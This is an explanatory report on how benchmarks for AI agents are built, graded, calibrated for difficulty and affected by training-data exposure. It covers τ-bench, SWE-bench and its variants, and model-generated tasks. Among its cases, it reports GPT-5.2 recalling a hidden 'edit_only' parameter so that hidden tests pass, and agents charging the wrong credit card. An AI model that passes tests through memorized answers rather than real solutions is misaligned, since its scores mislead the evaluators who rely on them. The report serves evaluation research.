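# How benchmarks for AI agents are built, calibrated for difficulty and saturated

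## What an agentic benchmark consists of

An agentic benchmark is a fixed set of multi-step tasks in a working software environment, with a rule for scoring the outcome. The tasks imitate jobs people do on a computer, such as fixing a bug in a program, changing an airline booking or editing a spreadsheet. The system under test is an AI agent, which is a language model that can run commands, edit files or query a database, and that sees the result of each action before choosing the next. Developers use the scores to compare models. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) points out that the scores also inform policy debates and system cards, the documents on capability and safety that developers publish with a model. The scores are suitable for these uses only if the tasks are sound and still hard enough to distinguish strong models from weaker ones.

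### The parts

The *task statement* describes what the agent has to do. The *environment* is the software the agent acts on, such as a code repository, a database or a desktop. The *harness*, which many papers call a scaffold, is the program around the model that gives it tools, stores its memory and runs the loop in which it acts. The *grader* checks whether a run succeeded, usually by running a set of tests or comparing end states. The *reference solution* is a correct solution to the task, and the *score* summarizes the grader's results.

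Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives two reasons to write a reference solution for a task. The solution proves that the task can be solved, and it shows whether the grader accepts a correct answer. The guide also separates the transcript, which is everything the agent wrote and did, from the outcome, which is the state it left behind. If an agent tells a customer that a flight is booked, that message is part of the transcript, while the outcome is whether the database holds a reservation.

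### One task, from request to verdict

τ-bench, which the customer-service AI company Sierra released in June 2024, grades by outcome. Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *τ²-Bench*, extended it to three domains, with 115 retail tasks, 50 airline tasks and 114 telecom tasks. The airline database holds 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations, and the agent has six tools that read from it and six that write to it. It also has a written company policy. A second language model plays the customer, following private instructions that the agent never sees.

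In an invented airline task that follows that pattern, the customer's instructions are to move a New York-Seattle flight from Friday to Saturday, accept only a non-stop flight, prefer the morning, and pay any price difference with the credit card on file.

The run starts from a fresh copy of the database. The customer writes that it needs to change a flight. The agent asks for a user ID, calls one tool to read the customer's profile and another to read the reservation, and checks whether the policy allows a change on that fare. It searches Saturday's flights and offers the two non-stop ones. The customer picks the morning flight and agrees to the price. The agent then makes its first change to the database, calling a tool that replaces the flight in the reservation and charges the card. The customer says goodbye and the run ends.

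The grader then runs the reference solution on a second fresh copy of the database. In this case, the solution amounts to one write call with the right reservation, flight and card. If the agent's database matches this second copy, the agent passes. Inspect Evals' *Tau2*, a version of the benchmark maintained in the UK AI Security Institute's open library of tests, documents this kind of replay for most tasks in a newer banking domain.

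The comparison doesn't depend on the steps the agent took. Reading doesn't change the database, so an agent can look up the profile before or after the reservation, search one-stop flights by mistake, or ask three questions where one would do. *A Matter of TASTE* (Keren, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) calls this method final-state evaluation and likewise concludes that many different sequences of actions are correct, provided they end in the target state. But the final databases must match, so an unwanted second booking or a charge to the wrong card counts as a failure. The customer's instructions therefore have to determine every choice that is recorded in the database.

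Other graders check less of the final state. In τ²-bench's telecom domain, the customer also has tools and can toggle airplane mode on a simulated phone when the agent suggests it. The grader checks specific conditions in the end state, such as whether the phone has service. SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software faults, runs the project's tests on the code after the agent has edited it.

### How this differs from questions and answers

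In a question-and-answer benchmark, a program compares the model's answer with a key, and a wrong answer has no other effect. An agent, however, can do damage while working toward a result. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran nine models on nine agentic benchmarks and used a language model to search the logs. Among other things, they found agents that booked flights with the wrong credit card. Some graders check for such side effects directly. *When Interfaces Speak* (2026) describes the grader of AppWorld, a benchmark of 750 tasks across nine simulated apps, as a set of tests for completion and for unintended changes.

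Agents' scores also vary a good deal from run to run. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) ran several combinations of model and harness ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset of SWE-bench. Each combination's highest and lowest scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the temperature (how randomly the model chooses its words) to zero did not help. Two runs typically diverge within the first few percent of their text, and a small early difference grows into a different strategy. Scores on single tasks can vary much more. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which uses real business software, one model earned 0.80 of the credit for an expense-reimbursement task on one run and 0.10 on another.

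Agentic benchmarks can be expensive to run. Kapoor and colleagues paid about $40,000 for 21,730 runs, a little under $2 each. One pass of GPT-4.1 over τ²-bench cost about $40 in 2025, and *EarlyEval* (2026) puts a single pass over SWE-bench Verified at several hundred dollars. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) reports a median cost of roughly $800 for taking one agent through eight agentic benchmarks. Much of the expense comes from the model rereading the growing conversation at every step. According to Inspect Evals, the 50 airline tasks alone can use 60 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) with a small model, and about four-fifths of those are cached input.

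An agent's score depends on both the model and the harness, and researchers disagree about how much the harness contributes. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites SWE-bench Pro scores for Claude Opus 4.5 of 45.9% in a standardised harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding product. That gap is much larger than the 2 to 4 points that papers often present as progress. But most such comparisons run each setup only once. As a control, Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, also reran setups with nothing changed. They tested seven models in three widely used harnesses. On the 45 hardest tasks of SWE-bench Verified, changing the harness flipped the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, the same share as an unchanged rerun. A few harness effects remained after accounting for this variation. One harness trailed by 8 to 9 points with one model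 and led a rival by 14 with another. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found a similar pattern on τ-bench, though on only 15 retail tasks. Changing the harness moved a model's score by up to 27 points, while rerunning one combination of model and harness moved it by 13.

A good part of the reported harness effect is probably noise, at least with current models. The rest is real but hard to predict, because the same harness can help one model and hurt another. This matters most for ranking models. Hardy and colleagues estimate the reliability of rankings on a scale where 1 means no noise. Depending on the benchmark, reliability is 0.94 to 0.99 for rankings of complete systems (model plus harness), but only 0.15 to 0.84 for rankings of the underlying models. Even unlimited similar tasks would raise the reliability of a model ranking by at most 0.10, since more tasks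 can't make up for too few harnesses. The figures for models are rough, because the nine benchmarks, out of 22, that supplied nearly all the runs had only two or three harnesses each.

### Pass rate, pass@k and pass^k

The *pass rate* is the share of runs or tasks that the grader accepts. It depends on which runs are counted. τ-bench's software treats an empty reply or a malformed tool call as a technical fault, retries it, and excludes the run if the fault persists. Yano, Hirako and colleagues (2026) counted those runs as failures in *J-tau*, a Japanese adaptation of the benchmark, which lowered the airline score of one small model, Qwen3.5-4B, from 93.3% to 28.7%. The scores of strong models, which rarely make such errors, barely changed.

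Because runs vary, two further measures are in common use. *Pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k tries succeeds. *Pass^k* is the probability that all k succeed. If an agent succeeds on a task with probability p and the tries are independent, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

An agent with p = 0.8 has a pass@3 of 1 − 0.2³ = 0.992 but a pass^3 of only 0.8³ = 0.512. Pass@k suits tasks where someone can check several attempts and keep a good one, such as writing a program that has tests. Pass^k is more informative for a customer-service agent, which gets one attempt per customer.

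Evaluators don't know p, the probability that a single run succeeds, so they run each task m times and count the c successes. They estimate pass@k as the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain at least one success, and pass^k as the share that contain only successes. If 8 of 10 runs succeed, every group of three includes a success because only two runs failed, so the estimate of pass@3 is 1. Of the 120 possible groups of three, 56 contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^3 is 0.47. The benchmark's figure for each metric is the average over tasks.

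That average equals the overall pass rate raised to the power k only if the agent is equally likely to solve every task. An agent that always solves 80% of the tasks and never solves the rest has a pass@3 and a pass^3 of 0.8. Real agents fall between this case and the uniform one. Bjarnason and colleagues measured a pass rate of 63.5% for Devstral-2, an open model, in one harness, with pass@5 at 76.2% and pass^5 at 49.1%. If the agent had had the same 63.5% chance of solving each task, those figures would have been about 99% and 10%. The agent therefore nearly always solved or nearly always failed most of the tasks.

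### How precise a score is

A pass rate also depends on which tasks the benchmark's makers happened to write. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the tasks as a random sample from a much larger population of possible tasks. The standard error is then the typical distance between the measured pass rate and the rate over that whole population. For pass rate p on n tasks, with one run each, it is

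√(p(1 − p)/n)

A score of 80% on 500 tasks has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/500) = 0.018, or about 1.8 points. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 76.5% to 83.5%. With 50 tasks at the same score, the standard error is 5.7 points. Inspect Evals reports GPT-5 at 58.0% on the airline tasks with a standard error of 7.1 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 44% to 72%. Such intervals are doubtful for samples that small because they rely on the central limit theorem, which applies to large samples. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against using the theorem with fewer than a few hundred data points.

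Running every task several times averages out the random variation between an agent's runs but doesn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from the choice of tasks. For Devstral-2, the formula gives a standard error of 2.2 points, while ten reruns on the same tasks had a standard deviation of 1.1. Variances are the squares of these numbers, so variation between runs accounts for roughly a quarter of the total variance, and even unlimited reruns would remove only that quarter. When two agents attempt the same tasks, the choice of tasks affects both scores, so Miller recommends comparing the agents task by task. Liu and Han calculate that with 445 tasks, such a comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 5 points.

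The formula also assumes that tasks are independent, but results on tasks that share a source tend to be correlated. Miller found that accounting for this correlation tripled the standard error on one reading test.

### Three demands that pull against each other

Keren and colleagues name three properties that a good benchmark needs. A task has *validity* if an agent can solve it with the information available and the grader accepts correct solutions and rejects wrong ones. *Coverage* is how much of the range of relevant tasks the benchmark samples. They measure it by how much the tool calls in the reference solutions differ from task to task. *Difficulty* must be set so that the tasks separate stronger agents from weaker ones, which is impossible if every agent solves every task or no agent solves any. A benchmark is saturated when the leading models score near the top and can no longer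 be told apart.

A benchmark's makers cannot raise all three at once. An easy way to make a customer-service task harder is to have the customer reveal less, but an instruction that leaves out too much no longer determines the right answer. Yano and colleagues found τ-bench tasks in which the customer had several payment cards and no instruction about which to use, so it was a matter of chance whether the agent's choice matched the reference solution. Such tasks lower scores without measuring the agent's ability. Anthropic advises that when a frontier model fails a task on every one of many attempts, the most likely cause is a broken task. An author who deletes every task that no model has solved will remove most of the broken ones, but also any sound ones that were beyond current models.

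The need for valid grading also limits which tasks a benchmark can cover. Final-state grading requires an end state that a program can check, which excludes work such as calming an angry customer or writing a market survey, where experts may disagree about what counts as good.

Choosing tasks that represent real use can conflict with choosing difficult ones. The telecom domain of τ²-bench has 2,285 possible tasks, each combining several faults in a customer's service. Barres and colleagues chose 114 of them to balance the types of request and the number of faults. Success rates fell steeply as tasks required more actions, and GPT-4.1 and o4-mini completed almost none of the tasks that needed more than seven. A selection that matched the calls of a real phone company would probably include more short, easy tasks, so scores would be higher and differ less between models.

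### Why hand-built tasks are costly

Writing one such task by hand means writing the customer's instructions, putting the right records in the database, working out the correct tool calls, and checking that the target state is consistent and reachable. Someone has to build the domain first. *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward* describes the simulated back ends of τ-bench and AppWorld as costly to build and revise, and Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench*, the 2026 version of τ-bench, needed 698 policy and product documents for its banking domain alone. Barres and colleagues concede that new domains still depend heavily on human experts. They also needed people to check their simulated customer, and annotators who read 100 airline conversations found 13 in which the customer's own mistakes made the task impossible. More than two years after τ-bench's release, and after several rounds of repairs, Yano and colleagues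 found that about one in ten of its airline and retail tasks still either was unsolvable or had no single right answer.

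## Building tasks from real records, and the problem of training exposure

Open-source software projects keep records that contain most of a benchmark task. Someone reports a bug, a programmer fixes it, and the fix often comes with tests that fail on the old code and pass on the new. The report can serve as the task statement, the old code as the environment, the fix as the reference solution and the tests as the grader. Collecting these records takes much less work than writing tasks by hand. But the records are public, so models may have trained on the solutions.

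### The SWE-bench pipeline

Most of these records are on GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code. A *repository* holds one project's code and its history. An *issue* is a post that reports a bug or asks for a feature. A *pull request* is a proposed change, which the project's maintainers *merge* if they accept it. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) turned the records of 12 popular Python repositories into tasks as follows.

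1. They collected all the pull requests from the 12 repositories, 93,139 in total.
2. They kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and also changed test files. A script found the issue by looking for phrases such as "fixes #24". This left 11,407 candidates.
3. They split each change in two. The edits to test files became the grader, and the remaining edits became the reference solution. The task statement was the text of the issue, plus any comments older than the first version of the fix, since later comments might give the solution away.
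4. They restored the code to its state just before the change and installed it, along with the other packages it needed at the time.
5. They ran the new tests on the old code, applied the reference solution and ran the tests again. A candidate survived only if everything installed and ran, and if at least one test failed before the fix and passed after it. This left 2,294 tasks.

One task comes from Django, a framework for building websites. The issue is that the login function queries the database even when it receives no username. The reference solution adds two lines that make the function return early if either the username or the password is missing. The agent gets the issue and the old code but not the new tests. To pass, it has to fix the tests that fail on the old code without breaking those that already pass. The median task has 51 tests that already pass.

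About 2.5% of the pull requests became tasks. Django supplied 850 tasks, more than a third of the benchmark, and the web framework Flask supplied 11. Most of the human work was in the fourth step, because Jimenez and colleagues worked out by hand how to install every release version of every project. OpenAI later had three experts review each of 1,699 tasks and kept 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified.

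### Automating the installation

Old code is hard to install because the packages it depends on have changed. In *SWE-bench Goes Live!*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2025) cite more than 200 hours of manual installation work for a similar dataset of 2,438 tasks. For their own benchmark, SWE-bench-Live, they automated this work with a language-model agent called RepoLaunch. The agent reads the project's setup files, picks a starting image with the right version of Python, installs the packages, runs the project's tests and tries again when something breaks. Installers fetch the latest package versions by default, and these are often incompatible with old code, so the agent downloads packages through a proxy that hides every release newer than the code. The first release of the benchmark had 1,319 tasks from 93 repositories, all based on issues opened since January 2024, and Zhang and colleagues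 planned to add more each month.

*SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues, 2025) used a cheaper method without an agent. A language model reads the setup files, writes up to three installation recipes, and revises a recipe if the error logs show a failure. This produced a working installation for at least one task in 31% of repositories.

The next version, *SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues, 2026), went back to an agent. On 103 tasks that people had already set up by hand, the fixed sequence of steps reproduced the manual result in 12% of first attempts and the agent in 20% to 27%, depending on its settings. With ten attempts, the agent reached about 60% and the fixed sequence 16%. To save money, the team still gave the agent just one attempt per repository, at a cost of about 9 cents each, or $1,900 for 21,692 repositories. Building and testing the candidates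 took 26,400 machine-hours.

| | SWE-bench | SWE-rebench | SWE-rebench V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests at the start | 93,139 | about 450,000, all linked to issues | 29.5 million |
| Candidates for installation | 11,407 | about 153,400 | 583,809 |
| Final tasks | 2,294 | 21,336 | 32,079 |
| Share of candidates kept | 20% | 14% | 5% |
| Repositories in the final set | 12 | 3,468 | 3,617 |
| Installation | by hand | language model, fixed steps | language-model agent |

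The automated pipelines lose more of their candidates, which hardly matters when there are so many, but it probably tilts the collection toward projects that are easy to install. The V2 pipeline also leaves out most software that needs several services running together, because each task has to fit in a single container (an isolated, reproducible copy of a software setup).

These pipelines have no equivalent of the experts who reviewed SWE-bench Verified. The 2025 pipeline used a language model trained on those experts' labels. It was 67% accurate at judging whether the tests were sound and 79% accurate at judging whether an issue was clear, where always giving the more common answer would have scored 80%. For V2, three language models had to agree that an issue was clear enough. In trials against human labels, the chosen prompt caught only about a tenth of the unclear issues, although 83%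 of those it flagged were unclear. Another model then labelled the remaining tasks for likely faults, such as tests that require a name that isn't in the issue. In a sample, five leading models solved 26% to 34% of the clean tasks within three tries, but only 4% to 8% of the suspect ones. The V2 collection is mainly for training agents, and it keeps the suspect tasks with their labels. Building a benchmark from it would still take a good deal of checking.

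### Putting bugs into working code

*SWE-smith* (2025) creates tasks by breaking working code. *SWE-at-Scale* (2026) describes one of its methods, in which a language model rewrites a piece of code from its specification instead of editing the original, so that the mistakes resemble those a programmer might make. An inserted bug becomes a task if it makes existing tests fail, and the original code is the reference solution. This method doesn't require finding a well-documented fix, and each project needs to be installed only once. *SWE-smith* obtained 267 tasks from Flask, compared with 11 in SWE-bench, with far less human effort and at little cost. Zhang and colleagues list the whole dataset at 50,000 tasks from 128 repositories.

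*SWE-smith* advises against using these tasks for evaluation because the pipeline produces no hidden tests. Inserted bugs can also be too simple. *SWE-Hub* (2026) notes that a flipped comparison sign meets every formal condition for a valid task but offers little to learn from. It instead uses one agent to create faults with effects far from their cause, and a second to write the bug report from the symptoms alone. *SWE-at-Scale* argues that a language model can only insert the kinds of bug it already knows about, and trains a model on real fixes to widen the range. None of these methods does much about training exposure, because the correct code is already public and a model that remembers it can fix the bug by restoring the original.

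### Security records and company documents

*CVE-Factory* (Luo, Zhang et al., 2026) builds tasks from entries in CVE, the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities. An entry often holds little more than a short description and some links, so one agent collects technical details from the web. Another writes the task statement, the tests and a reference solution. A third builds the environment without seeing the tests or the solution, so that it can't tailor the environment to them. Scripts then check that the program works normally and that the test for the vulnerability fails before the fix and passes after it. Further agents repair any parts that don't work together.

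Luo and colleagues first rebuilt 215 tasks that security experts had made by hand. In the experts' environments, 95% of the generated solutions passed the experts' tests. The experts' solutions passed the generated tests 96% of the time, excluding cases where the generated tests were stricter. An AI judge rated 26% of the generated test suites worse than the experts' own. Each task took 48 minutes on average, compared with the 5 to 24 hours that experts report.

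They then tried 454 entries published between May and December 2025, and 66.2% passed a check that people still had to do by hand. That is a high yield, but they had picked entries that looked reproducible. December 2025 alone brought 7,152 new entries, and many vulnerabilities involve proprietary software or special hardware. The resulting benchmark, LiveCVEBench, has 190 tasks and is meant to grow as new vulnerabilities appear. *SEC-bench* (2025) covers a narrower field, memory errors in C and C++ programs. Existing tools called sanitizers detect these errors when the program runs, so the grader can use them as a ready-made check.

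Inside companies, solved examples are often scarce and requirements keep changing. In *Continuous Benchmark Generation for Evaluating Enterprise-scale LLM Agents*, a Microsoft project, Saxena, Maurya and colleagues (2026) start from partly structured documents in which developers describe what they want done. Language models generate the benchmark from a few of these documents and can regenerate it when the requirements change. The case study is a large company that was moving its services from one deployment platform to another. Developers' documents like these are presumably less likely than GitHub content to appear in training data, but they contain no merged fix to serve as a reference solution, so the grader depends more on how accurately the language model interpreted them.

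### Public records are also training data

A model can learn the answer to a SWE-bench task by training on later versions of the project, which contain the fix, or on the release notes that describe it. It can also learn the answer from copies of the benchmark, which has been public since late 2023.

Jimenez and colleagues looked for signs of training exposure at the start by comparing performance on tasks from before and after 2023, and found little difference for most models. Claude 2, for example, solved 4.9% of the older tasks and 4.2% of the newer ones when told which files to edit. They considered this promising, but with scores that low the comparison could hardly have revealed much.

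The most direct evidence came from OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026). OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each task in the benchmark. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the task's ID, description, reference solution and tests. Over 15 turns, GPT-5 could vary its prompts and write the first words of the other model's reply to draw out details of the task. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new, task-specific information had appeared. A second judge checked the strongest cases to make sure GPT-5 hadn't given the answer away. OpenAI staff then read the strong examples they published.

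Each of the three models reproduced part of a fix or a task description for at least some tasks. The published examples aren't equally convincing:

- Gemini received only the ID of a Django task about usernames that end in a line break. It returned details of the task description word for word, the corrected pattern for valid usernames, and the exact line numbers of the change. It's hard to explain this without exposure.
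- GPT-5.2 received a fragment of the issue about logging in without a username. The fragment all but states the fix. But GPT-5.2 also produced the condition about a missing password, which the fragment doesn't mention.
- Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and method for a task from Astropy, an astronomy package, and quoted a comment and the lines of code below it. The fix had deleted those lines. They were therefore part of the old code, which any agent attempting the task would see anyway.

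OpenAI's post gives examples but no count of affected tasks. The probe also lacks a comparison with similar code from outside the benchmark, which matters because models memorize a lot of popular open-source code. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Liang and colleagues that made this comparison. In it, frontier models reproduced SWE-bench fixes far more often than matched code from elsewhere.

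A model that can recite a fix when questioned may still solve the task without relying on that memory. The Django `edit_only` case is more telling because the model recalled the detail during an ordinary attempt. The hidden tests use a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the task statement doesn't explicitly ask for, so a programmer who read only the issue could write a good solution and still fail. SWE-bench filters out tasks with unguessable names, but the filter checks for missing imports and attributes, and Python reports an unknown parameter as a different kind of error. GPT-5.2 passed. In its written reasoning, it recalled an "`edit_only` parameter maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2" (versions of Django) and decided to add it because hidden tests would check the new behavior. OpenAI counted 31 tasks that GPT-5.2 solved even though they had looked almost impossible.

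Exposure therefore helps most where a task is faulty, because a model can recall what the task statement left out. OpenAI audited the SWE-bench Verified tasks that an older model often failed and found serious faults in about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. When OpenAI published the audit, the best score on the benchmark was 80.9%. LLM Stats' *SWE-Bench Verified* page now lists Claude Fable 5 at 95.0%, or 25 failures, so the model must have passed at least 57 of the 82 faulty tasks. A model may be able to pass some of these by luck or by guessing the project's conventions, but memory probably contributed.

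OpenAI went further, arguing that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflect exposure, and stopped reporting scores on it. The evidence shows that exposure occurs and helps on some tasks, but not how many points it adds to a given model's score.

### Fresh tasks

A model can't have memorized a fix that didn't exist when it was trained. Jimenez and colleagues proposed adding tasks newer than any model's training data, and automatic installation later made this practical. SWE-rebench's public leaderboard (2026) highlights in red every result that includes tasks older than the model's release. The same models do worse on fresh tasks than on SWE-bench Verified, as we would expect if exposure inflates their Verified scores.

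| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Fresh tasks | Source of fresh tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 43.2% | 19.3% | SWE-bench-Live, 2024 to April 2025 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025) | 39.7% | 21.3% | SWE-rebench, March–April 2025 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.1% | 11.2% | SWE-rebench, March–April 2025 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 11.3% | 9.3% | SWE-rebench, March–April 2025 |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.0% | 64.4% | SWE-rebench, early 2026 |
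| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.6% | 62.3% | SWE-rebench, early 2026 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 80.2% | 54.6% | SWE-rebench, early 2026 |

In the 2025 rows, each model used the same harness on both sets. The 2026 scores on SWE-bench Verified come from Steel.dev, which mostly collects developers' own figures, so differences in the harness or in how long the model could reason may explain part of those gaps. GPT-5.2 gives the cleanest comparison of the three because it came out in December 2025, before any of the fresh tasks.

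Exposure probably explains much less than the whole gap, because the fresh tasks differ in other ways. Experts had removed many unclear and broken tasks from SWE-bench Verified, but nobody did the same for the fresh ones, and Badertdinov and colleagues expect lower scores for this reason. The fixes in SWE-bench-Live are also larger, averaging 103 lines in 3.3 files, against 33 lines in 1.7 files for the original SWE-bench. Larger fixes are much harder. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 48% of the tasks with a fix of under five lines in one file, but fewer than 10% of those with a fix that touched three or more files.

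Two comparisons within SWE-bench-Live avoid some of these problems. Zhang and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 23.0% of the tasks from repositories that SWE-bench had also used and 18.9% of the rest, even though the shared repositories were much larger. They suggest that agents may be overfitted to the SWE-bench repositories. But only 216 tasks came from those repositories, so the difference has a standard error of about 3 points and could easily be due to chance.

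They also sorted the tasks by date. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, so it could have trained on fixes from early 2024 but hardly on those from early 2025. Its success rate showed no clear trend across these dates, so having a fix in the training data apparently doesn't help much by itself. Exposure may help more with fixes that are also in a famous benchmark, since copies and discussions of them are widespread online. Similarly, in the 2025 SWE-rebench results, most models did about as well on tasks from March and April as on tasks from January. GPT-4.1 fell from 31.1% to 26.7%, but this is weak evidence because the benchmark has only 294 tasks.

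Keeping tasks fresh also limits the sample size and adds testing costs. The early-2026 window had 57 tasks from 46 repositories. By the formula in the previous section, a score of 64.4% on 57 tasks has a standard error of about 6 points, while the top 20 entries were within 7.3 points of each other. The leaderboard's own error figures, mostly between 0.5 and 3 points, cover only variation between repeated runs. Testing Claude Opus 4.6 five times on the 57 tasks cost about $320, and testing Claude Code cost about $1,400. Tests on each new window have to be paid for again. The collection is growing, and Andriushchenko (2026), in *SWE-rebench leaderboard*, counted 860 curated Python tasks in June. But pooling tasks from different months would include some that newer models may have seen.

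Scores from different months are also hard to compare. In February 2026 the maintainers dropped the 80-step limit, removed the worked examples from the prompt, and began supplying the names of functions that the tests call. The last change makes the tasks fairer but also easier.

### Private and legally protected code

*SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) tries to avoid code that models have trained on. Some of its tasks come from private repositories bought from startups. The rest come from public projects with copyleft licences, such as the GPL, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to share it on the same terms. The benchmark's makers expect companies to keep copyleft code out of commercial training data for legal reasons. People then checked and supplemented every task.

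A private repository is a stronger barrier than a licence, because it keeps the solution out of any web crawl, while a licence only gives developers a reason to leave the code out. When OpenAI ran its probe on SWE-Bench Pro, it still found some exposure, but the cases were much rarer and milder than for SWE-bench Verified, and no model produced a complete fix word for word.

Private code costs money, and outsiders can't inspect the tasks for faults. Inspection matters because the public tasks of SWE-bench Verified turned out to have many faults even after expert review. Keeping tasks private doesn't make them valid either. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro in February 2026 but withdrew the recommendation in July, after estimating that about 30% of its tasks were broken. Scores on SWE-Bench Pro are well below those on SWE-bench Verified, but the gap is weak evidence of training exposure because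 the makers of SWE-Bench Pro chose tasks that need larger changes across several files.

### Tasks written for the benchmark

The third option is to have experts write new tasks and solutions, which brings back much of the cost that public records were supposed to save. OpenAI's February post calls this approach resource-intensive but increasingly necessary. In the process Vrdoljak and colleagues describe, engineers write a change request for a codebase they know, usually a recent version of a public project. They are not allowed to use a bug that someone has already fixed in public, and they must write the solution themselves. A reviewer approves a draft before the engineer builds the environment and the grader. The engineer then confirms that the reference solution gets full marks and the untouched code gets none, and runs a frontier model on the task five times. A senior engineer checks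 the result.

Thirty-nine experts contributed, and the final 100 tasks came from 17 of them. The makers released 24 tasks and kept 76 private. They also compared every task with 93 public benchmark datasets to look for overlap.

This prevents a model from recalling the solution, because no public solution exists. A model may still know the project well, because 98 of the tasks are changes to public code with nothing added. The protection can also be lost, since some tasks address long-standing open issues that a project may later fix in public.

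The ExpertCrowd scores don't isolate the effect of exposure either. In November 2026 Claude Opus 5.5 led with 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra had 63.7%, but Vrdoljak and colleagues had selected the tasks to be hard for current models, and their grader gives partial credit. The much cheaper DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored about half as much as Claude on these tasks, yet on DeepSWE, another set of original tasks, the two scored within a point of each other, at around 72%. Experts wrote both sets from scratch, so the contrast more likely comes from task selection, grading or the harness than from memorized solutions. Measuring the effect of exposure would require two sets of tasks with the same authors, graders and difficulty, one of them published long enough before training for models to learn it.

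## Generating tasks with language models

Writing tasks by hand is slow and expensive, but a language model can write a task for a few dollars. Checking whether the task is sound is harder, because a model that generates a customer's request can also generate a wrong answer to it.

Generators work in one of two orders. In *scenario-first* generation, a model writes a situation and a request, then derives a solution and a grader. In *solution-first* generation, it starts with a working solution and writes a request to fit it. For an airline task, a scenario-first generator might start with a traveler who has to get home a day early, then work out which tool calls would arrange that. A solution-first generator would start with the tool calls, then describe a traveler who might need them. Scenario-first generation tends to produce realistic requests, but the solution may not exist, or the grader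 may be unable to detect it. Solution-first generation guarantees a solution, but the model still has to come up with a believable reason for it.

### Scenario first

*BenchAgents* (Butt, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2024) divides the work of building a benchmark among four agents, all running GPT-4o. A planning agent turns a task description into a plan that lists what can vary, which constraints a solution must meet and how to check it. A generation agent writes code that draws values from the plan, then writes the request. A verification agent checks each request for faults, and an evaluation agent writes the grader.

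Two benchmarks built this way have 2,000 problems each. The first is about scheduling meetings. A problem might ask for a 45-minute slot for six participants within four days, avoiding lunchtime. Code confirms that some slot meets every constraint, and the grader tests the answer against each constraint separately, so nobody has to write a reference solution. The second benchmark asks for long texts, such as a lesson plan that includes a hands-on activity and avoids digital tools. Code can't check whether such constraints contradict one another, so GPT-4o does. It rejected 27% of the requests as infeasible, and in a sample of 50 its verdicts matched those of human annotators 76% of the time. Model-based checks also grade the finished texts. In a sample of only 20 tasks, their results matched human judgments in 70% to 100% of cases, depending on the constraint.

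In *OpenComputer*, Wei, Ma and colleagues (2026) generated 1,000 agentic tasks for 33 desktop applications, including browsers, office software and drawing tools. They first had an agent write a checking program for each application, which reads the application's state from sources such as a browser's debugging interface, a settings database or a saved file. A model then proposed tasks from the point of view of someone with a job to do. It wasn't shown what the checking programs could detect, so that it wouldn't favor tasks that were easy to check. If no existing check covered a task's outcome, the agent tried to add one. Finally, the system created the files and settings that the task needed.

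Wei and colleagues looked for faulty checks by running a strong agent on 450 simple tasks and having a language model judge the runs. The model and the checking code disagreed on 159 tasks, and the code was wrong on 76. The system repaired 68 of the 76 automatically. On 120 other runs that people had graded, the code's agreement with people rose from 85.2% to 94.1%. A language-model judge agreed with people on only 95 of the 120, or 79%. The judge worked from screenshots, where a mistake such as typing two entries into one spreadsheet cell is nearly invisible.

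Those figures suggest that a model can help correct code that is more accurate than the model itself, because each disagreement between them is a case worth inspecting. But errors that the model and the code share produce no disagreement. The comparison with people also didn't test whether each task's checklist matched the request.

*Benchmark Everything Everywhere All at Once* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents BenchHarness, originally called Benchmark Agent, which also automates the choice of source material. A user describes in a few sentences what to test. The system splits this into subtasks, searches for existing datasets with suitable material, and writes new items from them. For example, it used a photo labeled as a German Shepherd to write a question about reassigning the dog's herding duties. Answering it requires recognizing the breed and knowing its historical role. The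 16 resulting benchmarks each have 200 questions about images or sound, so they aren't agentic tasks.

Reviewers checked the answers to all 3,200 questions and accepted 98.2%. GPT-6.1 Sol assisted them, but it had also written the questions and served as one of the two automatic judges, so an error it tends to make could pass every stage. The geography results suggest this may have happened. Reviewers rejected 7 of the 200 geography answers, yet GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash each scored 98.5%, or 3 wrong. Unless someone corrected the answers before the test, each model must have agreed with at least four that the reviewers had rejected.

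The questions were also too easy for GPT-6.1 Sol, the model that wrote them. It averaged 95% on the seven image benchmarks, while eight of nine open models averaged below 65%. This result is relevant to the debate over whether a model can write tasks beyond its own ability.

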